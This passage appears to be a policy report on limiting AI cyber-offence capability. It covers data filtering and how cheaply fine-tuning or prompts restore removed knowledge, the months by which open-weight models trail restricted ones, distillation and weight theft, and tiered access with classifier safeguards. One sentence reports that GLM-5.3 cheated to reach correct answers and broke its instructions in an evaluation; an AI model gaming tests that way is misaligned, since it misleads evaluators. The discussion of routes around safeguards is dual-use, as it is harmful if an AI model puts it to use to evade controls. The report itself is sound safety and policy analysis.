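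When the researchers retrained the models on biology, the masked model and the strictly filtered model each took 350 steps to catch up with an unfiltered one. The mildly filtered model took 325 steps, and a model treated with RMU took only 50. Masking is therefore about as durable as filtering, but it preserves more of the model's knowledge of neighbouring subjects and is less affected by labelling errors.

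In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) scaled the idea up to models with 5 billion weights. They gave the network a removable module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for specialised code. A developer can switch on any combination of modules, so one training run replaces the five that filtering needed in their experiment. With a module off, the model did about as badly on that subject as a model trained on filtered data, and the gap between it and an unfiltered model widened as the models got larger.

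The cybersecurity material in this experiment was about 40 million tokens of research papers, and the main measure was how well the model predicted other such papers. Ordinary code stayed in the main training text, so the model could still learn to program. The experiment shows that a developer can isolate the security literature, which is a much weaker result than isolating the ability to hack.

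Researchers have since used related methods on models with up to 32 billion weights. But *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) adds the removable parts to a finished model and targets unwanted behaviour, so the larger size is little evidence that such methods can keep knowledge out of a model.

### How cheaply someone can put it back

O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning "is not a very large amount." Anyone with the equipment and expertise to run 100 steps can run several thousand more at little extra cost. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that undoing the Deep Ignorance filter costs less than $100 for someone who already has the right text.

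The same researchers ran a similar experiment on models that learn from protein sequences instead of words. They left viral proteins out of the training data, then fine-tuned the models on them. Even for the largest model, with 3 billion weights, restoring the lost performance cost less than $80. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) report a weaker result for filtering. They removed the most medical fifth of the text, measured in tokens, from the training data of a model with 1 billion weights. The model then needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical articles, roughly the length of a novel, to predict such articles as well as an unfiltered model.

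| Experiment | Subject left out | Largest model | What it took to catch up with an unfiltered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Biological threats | 6.9 billion weights | Resisted up to 305 million tokens |
| Shilov and colleagues, filtering | Biology | 254 million | 85 to 92 million tokens |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Viral proteins | 3 billion | $47 to $79 of computing |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering | Medicine | 1 billion | 0.1 million tokens |
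| Glarou and Jaggi, with suppression | Medicine | 1 billion | 2.1 million tokens |

These figures differ so much partly because the researchers measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi stopped counting when the model could predict medical articles, which it may have learned to do partly by picking up their style and vocabulary. O'Brien and colleagues asked questions with right and wrong answers. Still, the difference is a reason not to treat 305 million tokens as what filtering generally achieves.

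The suppression in the last row is Glarou and Jaggi's own addition. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they take one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the discarded documents, which makes the model worse at predicting them. Gradient ascent badly damages a finished model, but here the ordinary training that follows can repair most of the harm. In a model with 1 billion weights, this made the medical knowledge 20 times as hard to restore, with little loss of general ability. The advantage over plain filtering grew with model size.

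O'Brien and colleagues expect attackers to lack suitable text more than computing power. Good documents on biological threats are scarce, and assembling them takes experts, but security text is easy to find. For a model built for security work, *RedSage* (2026) gathered 28,637 items from public sources, including penetration-testing write-ups, hacking tutorials and tool manuals, and added about 459,000 documents from security sites. Together these total roughly 850 million tokens, nearly three times what O'Brien and colleagues used to attack their own filter. Fine-tuning on such a collection would restore knowledge about hacking, but not necessarily the skill of writing exploits.

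### Knowledge that returns when the model is in use

Language models can use information in a prompt that was never in their training text, an ability called in-context learning. Someone who has the facts that were filtered out of a model's training can therefore supply them in a prompt, without retraining the model. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) argues that this defeats leaving material out of training as well as unlearning it afterward.

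"UnUnlearning" uses animals to illustrate how removing a concept from a model can fail to keep it out. Suppose a model knows that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big striped cat, and that a zebra is big, striped and gallops. The developer removes the concept of a tiger perfectly. The model still knows about cats, size and stripes, so a user who explains what a tiger is can get it to reason about tigers again. The developer could prevent this by removing stripes too, but then the model would no longer understand zebras.

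Shumailov and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, conclude that developers will need to screen prompts and answers however well they remove the knowledge. They ran no experiment, but O'Brien and colleagues later did, writing 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and asking each question with and without the summary. Given the summary, the filtered models answered well, like the unfiltered model. Circuit breaking made models fail even when the answer was in the prompt, so it compensates for this weakness of filtering. However, no combination of safeguards worked when the researchers both provided the summary and fine-tuned the model.

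O'Brien and colleagues point out that this may matter less than it seems, because a person who can find the right paper can also read it without a model's help. That is a fair point about a chatbot that answers questions, but it is weaker for a model that carries out tasks, because the user then gets the model's work as well as the information.

The developer of a hosted model can control what it looks up. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving the model access to a database of sensitive material only when it works for trusted users. But someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine can connect it to any source they like.

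### Does success in biology carry over to security?

Filtering worked in biology partly because the dangerous knowledge is concentrated in a few documents. Most web pages never mention the relevant terms, and a model that hasn't seen the few that do cannot easily work out their contents from the rest. Maiwald and colleagues found something similar with protein models, which needed data from a particular family of viruses to predict that family well and could not make up for missing data by generalising from other families. The researchers are therefore fairly optimistic about controlling access to the data.

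Knowledge of software flaws is harder to isolate. A model that has repaired memory errors in a thousand harmless programs can recognize one in a program it has never seen. The patches in an open-source project's history are some of the best lessons in repair, but each also shows where a flaw was. Filtering out this large collection of worked examples of vulnerabilities therefore also makes the model worse at fixing software.

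Even defining the forbidden material is difficult. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a test of how models handle security requests, takes 430 tasks from vulnerable software and splits each into three phases. In one task, based on a flaw in the programming language PHP, the first phase is to explain the flaw, the second is to write a proof of concept that shows the flaw is real by crashing PHP, and the third is to write an exploit that turns the crash into something an attacker can use. A filter might reasonably keep the explanation and the proof of concept and discard the exploit. But public code collections use the labels "proof of concept" and "exploit" inconsistently, so the filter would have to determine what each piece of code does.

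*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) trains an existing model further so that it treats marked passages differently, without filtering anything. The method started in biology, where general Wikipedia text was enough to protect the model's other abilities. Moving to cybersecurity required adding 4,173 security documents for the model to keep, because harmless security knowledge "lies closer to the hazardous content" and the model otherwise tended to refuse legitimate questions.

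Rathi and Radford also say that filtering is hard to get right for dual-use information, which has both good and bad uses. Their classifier removes text related to a subject, but a developer wants to remove any text that improves the dangerous skill. The two kinds of text overlap well in medicine, but in security some of the most useful training for an attacker may be a programming textbook that never mentions attacks.

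A security filter could still remove finished exploits, manuals for attack tools and step-by-step write-ups while leaving most ordinary code in the training data. The model would learn fewer ready-made attacks, which might hinder it most on badly run office networks, where weaknesses are common and the methods well known. But it could also look up those methods most easily. The filter would probably do less to stop a model that programs well from finding new flaws. The experiments described here don't settle how much such a filter would help, because none of them trained a model that could write working exploits.

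### Future models and released ones

A developer can filter pretraining text only when it starts a new pretraining run, and companies do not do that for every release. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base as GLM-5.2, so a filter introduced between the two would not have changed the base. The developer would also have to check the later stages of training, because practice tasks can teach hacking to a model that read nothing about it, and training text written by an older, unfiltered model may contain the material the filter removed from web pages.

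Filtering can make a hosted model safer even if the model keeps some of the skill. Rathi and Radford suggest that a model without ready knowledge of a subject will have to reason about it at length, which gives a safety classifier more chances to detect the user's intent. Like the developers of RMU, they propose keeping a full version for trusted users. The developer could make it by training the omitted material back in, which the two researchers expect to be fairly efficient for the developer but still quite expensive for an attacker. Masking produces both versions from a single run, because the developer can keep a copy of the model saved before the deletion.

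Leaving dangerous material out of a new open-weight model's training data is more durable than most unlearning, but it doesn't affect the copies of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 that people have already downloaded. Attackers can keep using those copies, and they have little reason to switch to a filtered successor until it is so much better at programming that the missing security knowledge no longer matters.

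## How soon competitors match a restricted model

A company that keeps a dangerous skill out of its model, or limits who may use it, gains only as much time as others need to get an equivalent. They can train a similar model, train a copy on the restricted model's answers, steal its weights, or make up for a weaker model with a better harness.

| Route | What the follower needs | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
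| Independent training | A strong programming model, practice tasks that a program can check, and a lot of computing power | Too few chips, engineers or funds, or a decision not to train for attacks |
| Distillation | A large number of answers from the stronger model | Closing suspicious accounts and blocking the answers that matter |
| Stolen weights | A way into the developer's systems, and hardware to run the model | Good security around the weights |
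| A better harness | A model that already has much of the skill, security experts and money for many attempts | Tasks that the model fails however often it tries |

### A rival laboratory

The fastest follower so far was another American company, OpenAI. AISI tests models on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Attacking it takes 32 steps, or roughly 20 hours for a human expert. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second, and AISI concluded that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

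No company trains a model of this size from scratch in a few weeks. OpenAI must have been well into developing GPT-5.5 when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so nothing Anthropic did with its own model in April could have held GPT-5.5 back.

GPT-5.5 did not quite match Mythos Preview. Epoch AI combined about fifteen security tests, mostly of exploit writing, into one index and plotted each model's score against its release date. The best scores had risen in a straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. The 90 percent intervals are wide, at 3 to 13 months for Mythos Preview and 1 to 5 months for GPT-5.5, so the true difference could be small.

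Epoch AI also explains why many people thought the two models were equal. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, instead of the stronger version that Project Glasswing's members received. Others had compared the models on old tests on which both scored near the maximum.

Harder tests showed differences between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that evaluates AI models, published scores for both in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). On ExploitBench, which tests writing exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine, Mythos Preview scored 57 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 41 percent. On a set of hacking puzzles from a training site, GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher, with 71 percent to Mythos Preview's 66 percent. OpenAI had therefore matched or passed Mythos Preview at once on the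 puzzles, but not on writing exploits.

A single company's models can also get better at writing exploits very quickly. ExploitGym gives a model two hours to exploit each of 898 repaired flaws in widely used software. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of them using the intended flaw, while the same company's Opus 4.6, from two months earlier, succeeded on 15. A rival that scores far lower on such a test may be only one model generation behind.

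### Copying answers and stealing weights

To distil a hosted model, a competitor signs up as a customer, sends the model a great many tasks, keeps the best answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This saves much of the work of discovering what good answers look like, but the competitor still needs a capable model to start from and the computers to train it.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that in July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot AI of using the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3. If the accusation is true, the copying probably affected only the last stages of Kimi K3's training, because Fable 5 went on sale only five weeks before Kimi K3 came out and Anthropic had switched Fable off for part of that period.

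The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain why Kimi K3's results are strong in general but weak in security. Anthropic's safety classifiers block advanced requests for help with attacks, so a competitor that collected Fable's answers would get plenty of programming and almost no exploit writing. The pattern is weak evidence that Moonshot distilled Fable, though, because GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 were even worse at exploits, and nobody suspects Opus 4.6 of copying a rival. Models seem to learn exploit writing late, however they were trained.

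A classifier that blocks customers from getting exploits also blocks competitors from collecting them as training data, which makes the skill harder to copy. It does not stop a competitor from copying ordinary programming skill, which a model needs before it can benefit from training on security tasks. The competitor could then add that training itself.

Anyone who stole the weights would have the whole skill at once, with no classifier in front of it, so the lag would be zero. At one byte per weight, a model as large as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, takes up about 2.8 terabytes. That fits on a single hard drive, but a company that watches its network should notice so much data leaving. The thief would also need expensive hardware to run the model. An intelligence service might well keep a stolen model to itself, in which case measurements of the lag between published models would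 miss it.

### What Aisle gave its small models

Many sceptics say that cheap models can already do what Mythos Preview does, so attackers don't need to catch up with it. Their main source is a post that Stanislav Fort of the security company Aisle published within two days of Anthropic's announcement. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists Bruce Schneier, Davi Ottenheimer and the AI critic Gary Marcus among the people who quoted the post. Press coverage went further, as in The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*.

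Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, divides the work into separate jobs: searching a large program for the parts worth examining, spotting the flaw in the right part, weeding out false alarms, writing a patch and, for an attack, writing the exploit. His experiments mostly tested whether a model can spot a flaw in the right part.

Fort took flaws that Anthropic had showcased and isolated the code containing each one. For a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, Fort also explained in the prompt what the code was for and which part of its input came from the network. All eight models found the flaw in a single reply. The smallest of them uses only 3.6 billion weights at a time and costs 11 cents per million tokens.

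Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a different task, which was to search whole programs for vulnerabilities on its own. A commenter in the discussion thread *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared this to finding a needle in a haystack, and Fort's version to telling a needle from a single straw.

The small models did much worse on the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, which is subtler. Only one of the eight, GPT-OSS-120b, identified the full problem. Another, which had done well on the FreeBSD flaw, classified the OpenBSD code as secure.

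After a reader pointed out that one model still reported the FreeBSD flaw in repaired code, Fort tested six models three times on each version, flawed and repaired. The models reported a flaw in all 18 runs on the flawed code, but also in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time.

False alarms matter enormously in a real search, because most code is fine. Suppose a program has 10,000 pieces, of which 10 contain a flaw, and a model catches all 10 but raises a false alarm on two-thirds of the rest:

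false alarms = 9,990 × 12/18 = 6,660

Someone would have to read 666 false reports for every real one. The repaired code closely resembled a known flaw, so the false-alarm rate on ordinary code should be lower. But even a 1 percent rate would produce about 100 false alarms for 10 real flaws. A good harness can discard many of them automatically, for instance by running the program to see whether the supposed flaw does anything. Fort himself says the system around the model has to do this filtering. A model that can write exploits has an advantage here, because a working exploit proves the flaw is real.

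Fort told the models which of FreeBSD's defences were missing and asked how an attacker might exploit the flaw. They reasoned sensibly, but none thought of the step he considers the creative part of Mythos Preview's exploit. Some suggested other approaches, which he did not test. He says the experiments do not show that open models can find such a flaw and turn it into an attack by themselves.

Fort's better evidence is the flaws Aisle has found in real software. Between mid-2025 and April, its system discovered more than 180 confirmed flaws in over 30 projects. In a later post, *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, he says Aisle and Anthropic were each publicly credited with finding three FreeBSD flaws in the same release cycle. In an exchange with a critic, he adds that Aisle found six flaws in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, after Mythos Preview had found one.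 The maintainer of curl told Epoch's readers that he saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found problems "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than earlier tools.

These discoveries did require searching whole programs. But Aisle made them with its full system, its own experts and a range of models that included Anthropic's, so they don't show what a small model can do alone. Counts of credited flaws also depend on where each company looked and how much it spent. In June, the Chinese security company 360 made a similar claim for a system that combines models with security data and tools. CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* notes that nobody had independently verified the claim.

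A weaker model in an expert's harness could therefore rival Mythos Preview at finding flaws from the day Mythos Preview was announced. Epoch AI largely agrees, as it doubts that Mythos Preview was a large advance at finding flaws on a fixed budget. But Aisle has not shown a small model writing the kind of exploits at which Mythos Preview led.

### Measuring the lag of open-weight models

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* directly measured the lag between open-weight and hosted models in July 2026. The institute matched each open-weight model with an earlier hosted model that had about the same score, then counted the months between their release dates.

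The comparison used 70 short tasks, from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that take more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older, at every level of difficulty. V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

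The open-weight models did worse on The Last Ones, where a model has to keep a long attack going. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did not get as far as Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leader in security when it came out. AISI's overall figure of four to seven months therefore understates how far V4-Pro lags on this kind of task. The institute treats these results as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few simulated networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task.

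AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed. The gap may have been slightly smaller than reported, since AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models. Price narrows it further in practice, because someone with a fixed budget can try far more often with the weaker models. A full-length attempt on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

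CAISI reached a similar figure by another method, which combines scores from several tests. On its scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten, which raises a 50 percent chance to about 91 percent. GLM-5.2's security skill was close to that of Opus 4.6, from four months earlier. Its overall ability was close to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a lag of six months.

Other estimates of the general lag are shorter. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, calculated an average lag of four months since January 2026 on Epoch AI's general index. The gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated the lag at three months. So open models were falling slightly further behind in general capability while AISI found them catching up in security, but neither change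 is large enough to extrapolate from.

| Measured by | Follower | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, short security tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, short security tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI, The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| AISI, The Last Ones | DeepSeek V4-Pro | More than 7 months |
| CAISI, security tests combined | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| CAISI, overall ability | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
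| Edwards and Emberson, general ability | Leading open-weight models | 4 months on average |

Public tests may understate how long competitors take to match a restricted model, because developers can train for those tests, deliberately or by accident. CAISI measured GLM-5.2 at 75 percent and Mythos Preview at 90 percent on a public programming test. On a private test that requires rewriting programs in another language, they scored 42 and 80 percent.

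These figures also describe the past. GLM-5.2 matched models from February, before the jump that Mythos Preview made in April. AISI warned that its result could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat that jump. But Andrew Strait, an AISI official, had said in June that open-weight models might be only five to seven months behind and could soon have similar skills (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*).

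### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

AISI and CAISI jointly tested the next candidate, Kimi K3, in July and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2 and 76 percent for the leading American models. It did not gain full control of the browser engine in any of the 41 tasks, whereas the leading American models did so in 20 on average. Schneier was therefore wrong in August to treat Kimi K3 as their equal, at least on exploits.

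Kimi K3 came closer on The Last Ones, reaching step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and between steps 28 and 29 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, only three months after Mythos Preview first did so. The two most reliable American models succeeded in six and seven attempts out of ten.

How much that unreliability matters depends on the target. If each attempt has a 1 in 10 chance, the chance of at least one success in seven attempts is

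1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 52 percent

An attacker who can keep retrying may not care that the model usually gets stuck, but on a monitored network the failed attempts would raise the alarm. The Last Ones has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so it can't measure the effect of monitoring. It also contains a route planted for the attacker, and ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. The agencies could run only some of their tests on Kimi K3 because of how it was hosted.

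The security firm Irregular, which ran Kimi K3 on its own machines, found similarly mixed results. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to solve any part of CyScenarioBench, the firm's private test of long attacks. Every publicly evaluated model had scored zero on that test at the end of 2025, and hosted models began to succeed early in 2026. Kimi K3 solved nothing in Irregular's hardest test, an open-ended search for flaws in real systems. Irregular thinks unreliability over long tasks limited the model more than gaps in its security knowledge did.

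Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 and released the weights about two weeks later, after what *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes as a safety evaluation with vetted partners. In Z.ai's own figures, which nobody had verified at the time, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known flaws, and Mythos 5 scored 83.8 percent. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent and Mythos 5 scored 78.0 percent. In a timed test of writing attacks, GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks in two hours and Mythos 5 completed 181. With six hours, the totals were 130 and 247, so Mythos 5 gained more from the extra time.

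GLM-5.3's claimed ExploitBench score is close to the 57 percent that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, though Z.ai and CAISI may have run the test differently. Fasano and colleagues, writing for Anthropic, also judged that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete exploits by itself. Both companies had an interest in such a comparison, because Z.ai was advertising its model and Anthropic was arguing that Chinese open-weight models lacked safeguards.

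Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's security index, scored where the leading hosted models had been six to seven months earlier. Six to seven months before GLM-5.3's release, in early 2026, Anthropic had not yet announced Mythos Preview. By this measure, GLM-5.3 was still somewhat weaker than Mythos Preview overall, even if it was close on ExploitBench.

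Scores like these also need checking, because a model that breaks the rules to reach the right answer may have shown a different skill from the one the test was meant to measure. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that Irregular found GLM-5.3 carried out successful multistage attacks in one evaluation and violated its instructions in another.

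Results outside the standard tests suggest that GLM-5.3's ability is real. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI used the model to build a web page that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited it with Firefox. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models and says he is not a security expert, believes GLM-5.3 crosses the threshold set by Mythos Preview. He adds that an exploit is only one part of an attack, since somebody still has to bring victims to the page.

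Meanwhile the leading companies' models had improved. On December 1 AISI reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had solved its new and much harder simulated network, Zero Energy, in every completed run. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Zero Energy has stronger defences and no planted route. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months building it and that a model solved it on the first try.

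According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs took 15.4 hours or less, and a typical run cost $168. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI has not yet tested other companies' models on Zero Energy, so we don't know how far behind they are on it. But if GPT-5.6 Sol could not solve it, an open-weight model at the early-2026 level almost certainly couldn't either.

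### What a few months amount to

A lag in months says little about the difference in skill unless one also knows how fast the leaders are improving. AISI expresses progress as the length of task that a model can complete, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. If that length doubles every *D* months, a follower that is *L* months behind manages tasks that are shorter by a factor of

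2^(*L*/*D*)

Suppose the length of task that leading models can do doubles every 4.7 months. The leader can then do tasks about 1.8 times as long as a follower four months behind (2^(4/4.7)), and about 2.8 times as long as a follower seven months behind. When the leader can do a ten-hour task, the follower can do a task of about five and a half hours if it is four months behind, or about three and a half hours if it is seven months behind.

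AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had estimated at the end of 2025 that the length of tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months. At that pace, the same lags would have left followers' models completing tasks only 1.4 to 1.8 times shorter than the leader's. When progress speeds up, followers can therefore stay the same number of months behind while the gap in what their models can do widens.

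Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the 4.7-month trend. If a leader jumps seven months ahead of the trend and its followers stay on it, the factor of 1.8 to 2.8 rises to roughly 5 to 8. This was presumably the situation for a while after April. The calculation is only a rough illustration, because it combines Epoch AI's estimate of the jump with AISI's measure of task length. Followers can also jump, as GLM-5.3 did.

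A ratio of task lengths also doesn't show whether a follower is skilled enough to carry out a particular attack. The follower may already have all the skill needed to attack a badly run office network, but if it can complete only most of a browser exploit, it has produced nothing an attacker can use.

### "Already matched", "within months" and "inevitable"

Competitors have already matched restricted models at finding flaws. Aisle's system could compete with Mythos Preview from the start, and GLM-5.3 reached Mythos 5's score at reproducing flaws. Claims that competitors had also matched these models at writing exploits were wrong in the spring and summer of 2026. By the autumn, GLM-5.3 had come close to Mythos Preview but was still well behind Mythos 5, and nothing suggests that an open-weight model can do what GPT-6 Astra did in AISI's test. Claims that competitors have matched a particular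 model tend to become true some months after people first make them.

The claim "within months" has much better support. Several organisations using different methods estimate that open-weight models are four to seven months behind in security, and a rival American laboratory reached some of the same milestones within weeks. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models at the level of Mythos Preview to become widely available in 6 to 12 months. If GLM-5.3 counts, it took about three. The signatories of the June open letter were therefore right that Chinese models were only months behind, although at the time the leading models could write browser exploits and the Chinese models could not yet do so.

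Every measured lag reflects decisions by a handful of companies to train strong models and publish their weights, so the evidence does not show that the skill's spread is inevitable. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports, for example, that Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights under a licence that lets people modify and redistribute the model. If every leading developer adopted the restraint that Moonshot and Alibaba showed in the autumn, rival laboratories would probably still match each other, but the skill would stay on computers where somebody can cut off access.

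A single company could still release an unrestricted model, perhaps one that picked up the skill from programming, as Opus 5 apparently did. Delaying the spread of the skill is therefore a more realistic aim than keeping it scarce permanently, and the length of the delay depends partly on what developers choose to do.

Leading developers can shorten the time competitors need to catch up. Anthropic announced that the skill was achievable and described the harness it had used, which Fort says closely resembles the systems that Aisle and others had built. Cheng and colleagues also published the harness and data for their test on smart contracts, which a competitor could turn into practice tasks.

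Nobody has measured how many weeks any of this saved a competitor. Academic researchers built ExploitBench and ExploitGym and would probably have published them anyway. Without public tests, AISI and CAISI would also have found it harder to tell how far behind Kimi K3 was. A leading developer that wanted to lengthen the lag could still publish its scores but keep its practice tasks and successful attack transcripts private, since those would help a competitor train a model far more than the scores.

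## Withholding and recalling a model

The developer of a hosted model can decide how much of the model's skill to make available for each request. This avoids the main drawback of removal and omission, because vetted defenders can still use the whole skill and the developer can change the rules quickly. But the model is just as dangerous in the hands of anyone who gets past those rules.

### From request to answer

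On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released a single set of weights as two products, Fable 5 for everyone and Mythos 5 for a small group of defenders. Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable 5 with its security safeguards lifted, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

Anthropic screens requests to Fable 5 in two stages. A probe, a small program that reads the model's activations, checks all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a safety classifier trained on examples of forbidden exchanges. The system then combines the two results to decide whether to block. The probe presumably goes first because running the classifier on every message would take far more computation.

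When the system blocks a request in Anthropic's app, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the app tells the user about the switch. Companies that connect their own software to Fable 5 get a refusal instead, unless they have set up the same fallback. Anthropic also keeps all traffic for 30 days, even from business customers, to look for attacks spread over many requests.

Sending risky requests to a weaker model withholds only the difference in capability between the two models. That difference is large for Firefox exploits, where Mythos 5 completed ten times as many as Opus 4.8, but small for reproducing known flaws, where the two scored less than six percentage points apart on CyberGym. Opus 4.8 also has milder safeguards, so users redirected to it get somewhat less help than its scores suggest.

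Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, a practice that *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) calls a safety margin. If the classifier blocked only clearly dangerous requests, a user who made one look slightly more innocent would get a dangerous answer. Because the classifier also blocks requests that are probably harmless, a user who gets past it with the same trick usually gets only a harmless answer that would otherwise have been blocked. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that this would annoy customers.

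In Anthropic's early data, fewer than 5 percent of Fable 5 sessions involved a switch to Opus 4.8. That figure includes switches over biology, chemistry and suspected distillation as well as security. Few customers are attackers, so most of the switches were probably unnecessary.

On ExploitBench, where the tasks are open requests for exploits, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. The delay suggests that the system often can't detect an attack until much of the work has appeared. The testing firm 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying to get ransomware out of a model with very similar safeguards, and also found that the classifiers detected the overall pattern once enough pieces had appeared together.

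### Choosing who gets the full skill

In Project Glasswing, Anthropic picks organisations that defend or build critical software and gives them a model with its security safeguards lifted. The original group of about 50 grew in June to 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to the blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026). Most of the protection comes from choosing members carefully, since the classifiers no longer block their requests.

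OpenAI accepts applications from both individuals and organisations and sorts them into tiers. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) lists checks for its Daybreak programme, including identity verification, monitoring and a legal declaration about how the applicant will use the model. Since September 1, individual members have also had to log in with a hardware security key, a small physical device, so a stolen password alone is not enough to get in. The rules of an earlier programme, set out in OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, forbid approved customers from extending their access to their own customers.

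Daybreak Blue is for most defenders, who review code, analyse malicious software or respond to attacks. Daybreak Red is for people whose authorised work includes writing exploits. In August, OpenAI measured how often its models completed advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model, completed 1.5 percent of them with its normal safeguards and 2.0 percent with Daybreak Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the model for Daybreak Red, completed 95.0 percent.

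Daybreak Blue switches off the outside classifiers, so any refusal of these requests must come from GPT-5.6 Sol's own training. OpenAI therefore trained a separate model for Daybreak Red, whereas Anthropic mostly lifts the safeguards around one set of weights. OpenAI's approach has an advantage if someone gets into the middle tier without permission, because the model there still refuses nearly all of the most dangerous work.

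The newer GPT-6 Astra started with tighter rules. The public version reviews code and writes patches but refuses to write exploits, even ones that only demonstrate a flaw, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. The first testers with full access included the US government and companies already in OpenAI's trusted-access programme. OpenAI declined to name the companies when Fortune (2026) asked. It planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue once it was satisfied with how the model behaved with the first testers.

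| Model and tier | Who may use it | How many | Advanced security requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, later Mythos 5 | Members of Project Glasswing | About 50 organisations in April, 150 in June | Allowed |
| Fable 5 | Any customer | Hundreds of millions of people, according to Anthropic | Classifiers flagged 407 of 410 exploit attempts |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | Approved defenders | No figure for this tier | Model completed 2.0 percent |
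| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | Approved exploit researchers and testers | No figure for this tier | Model completed 95.0 percent |
| GPT-6 Astra, public version | Ordinary customers | No figure | Model refused 91.5 percent in a test of bypass attempts |
| GPT-6 Astra, full access | US government and unnamed companies | A "small group" | Allowed |

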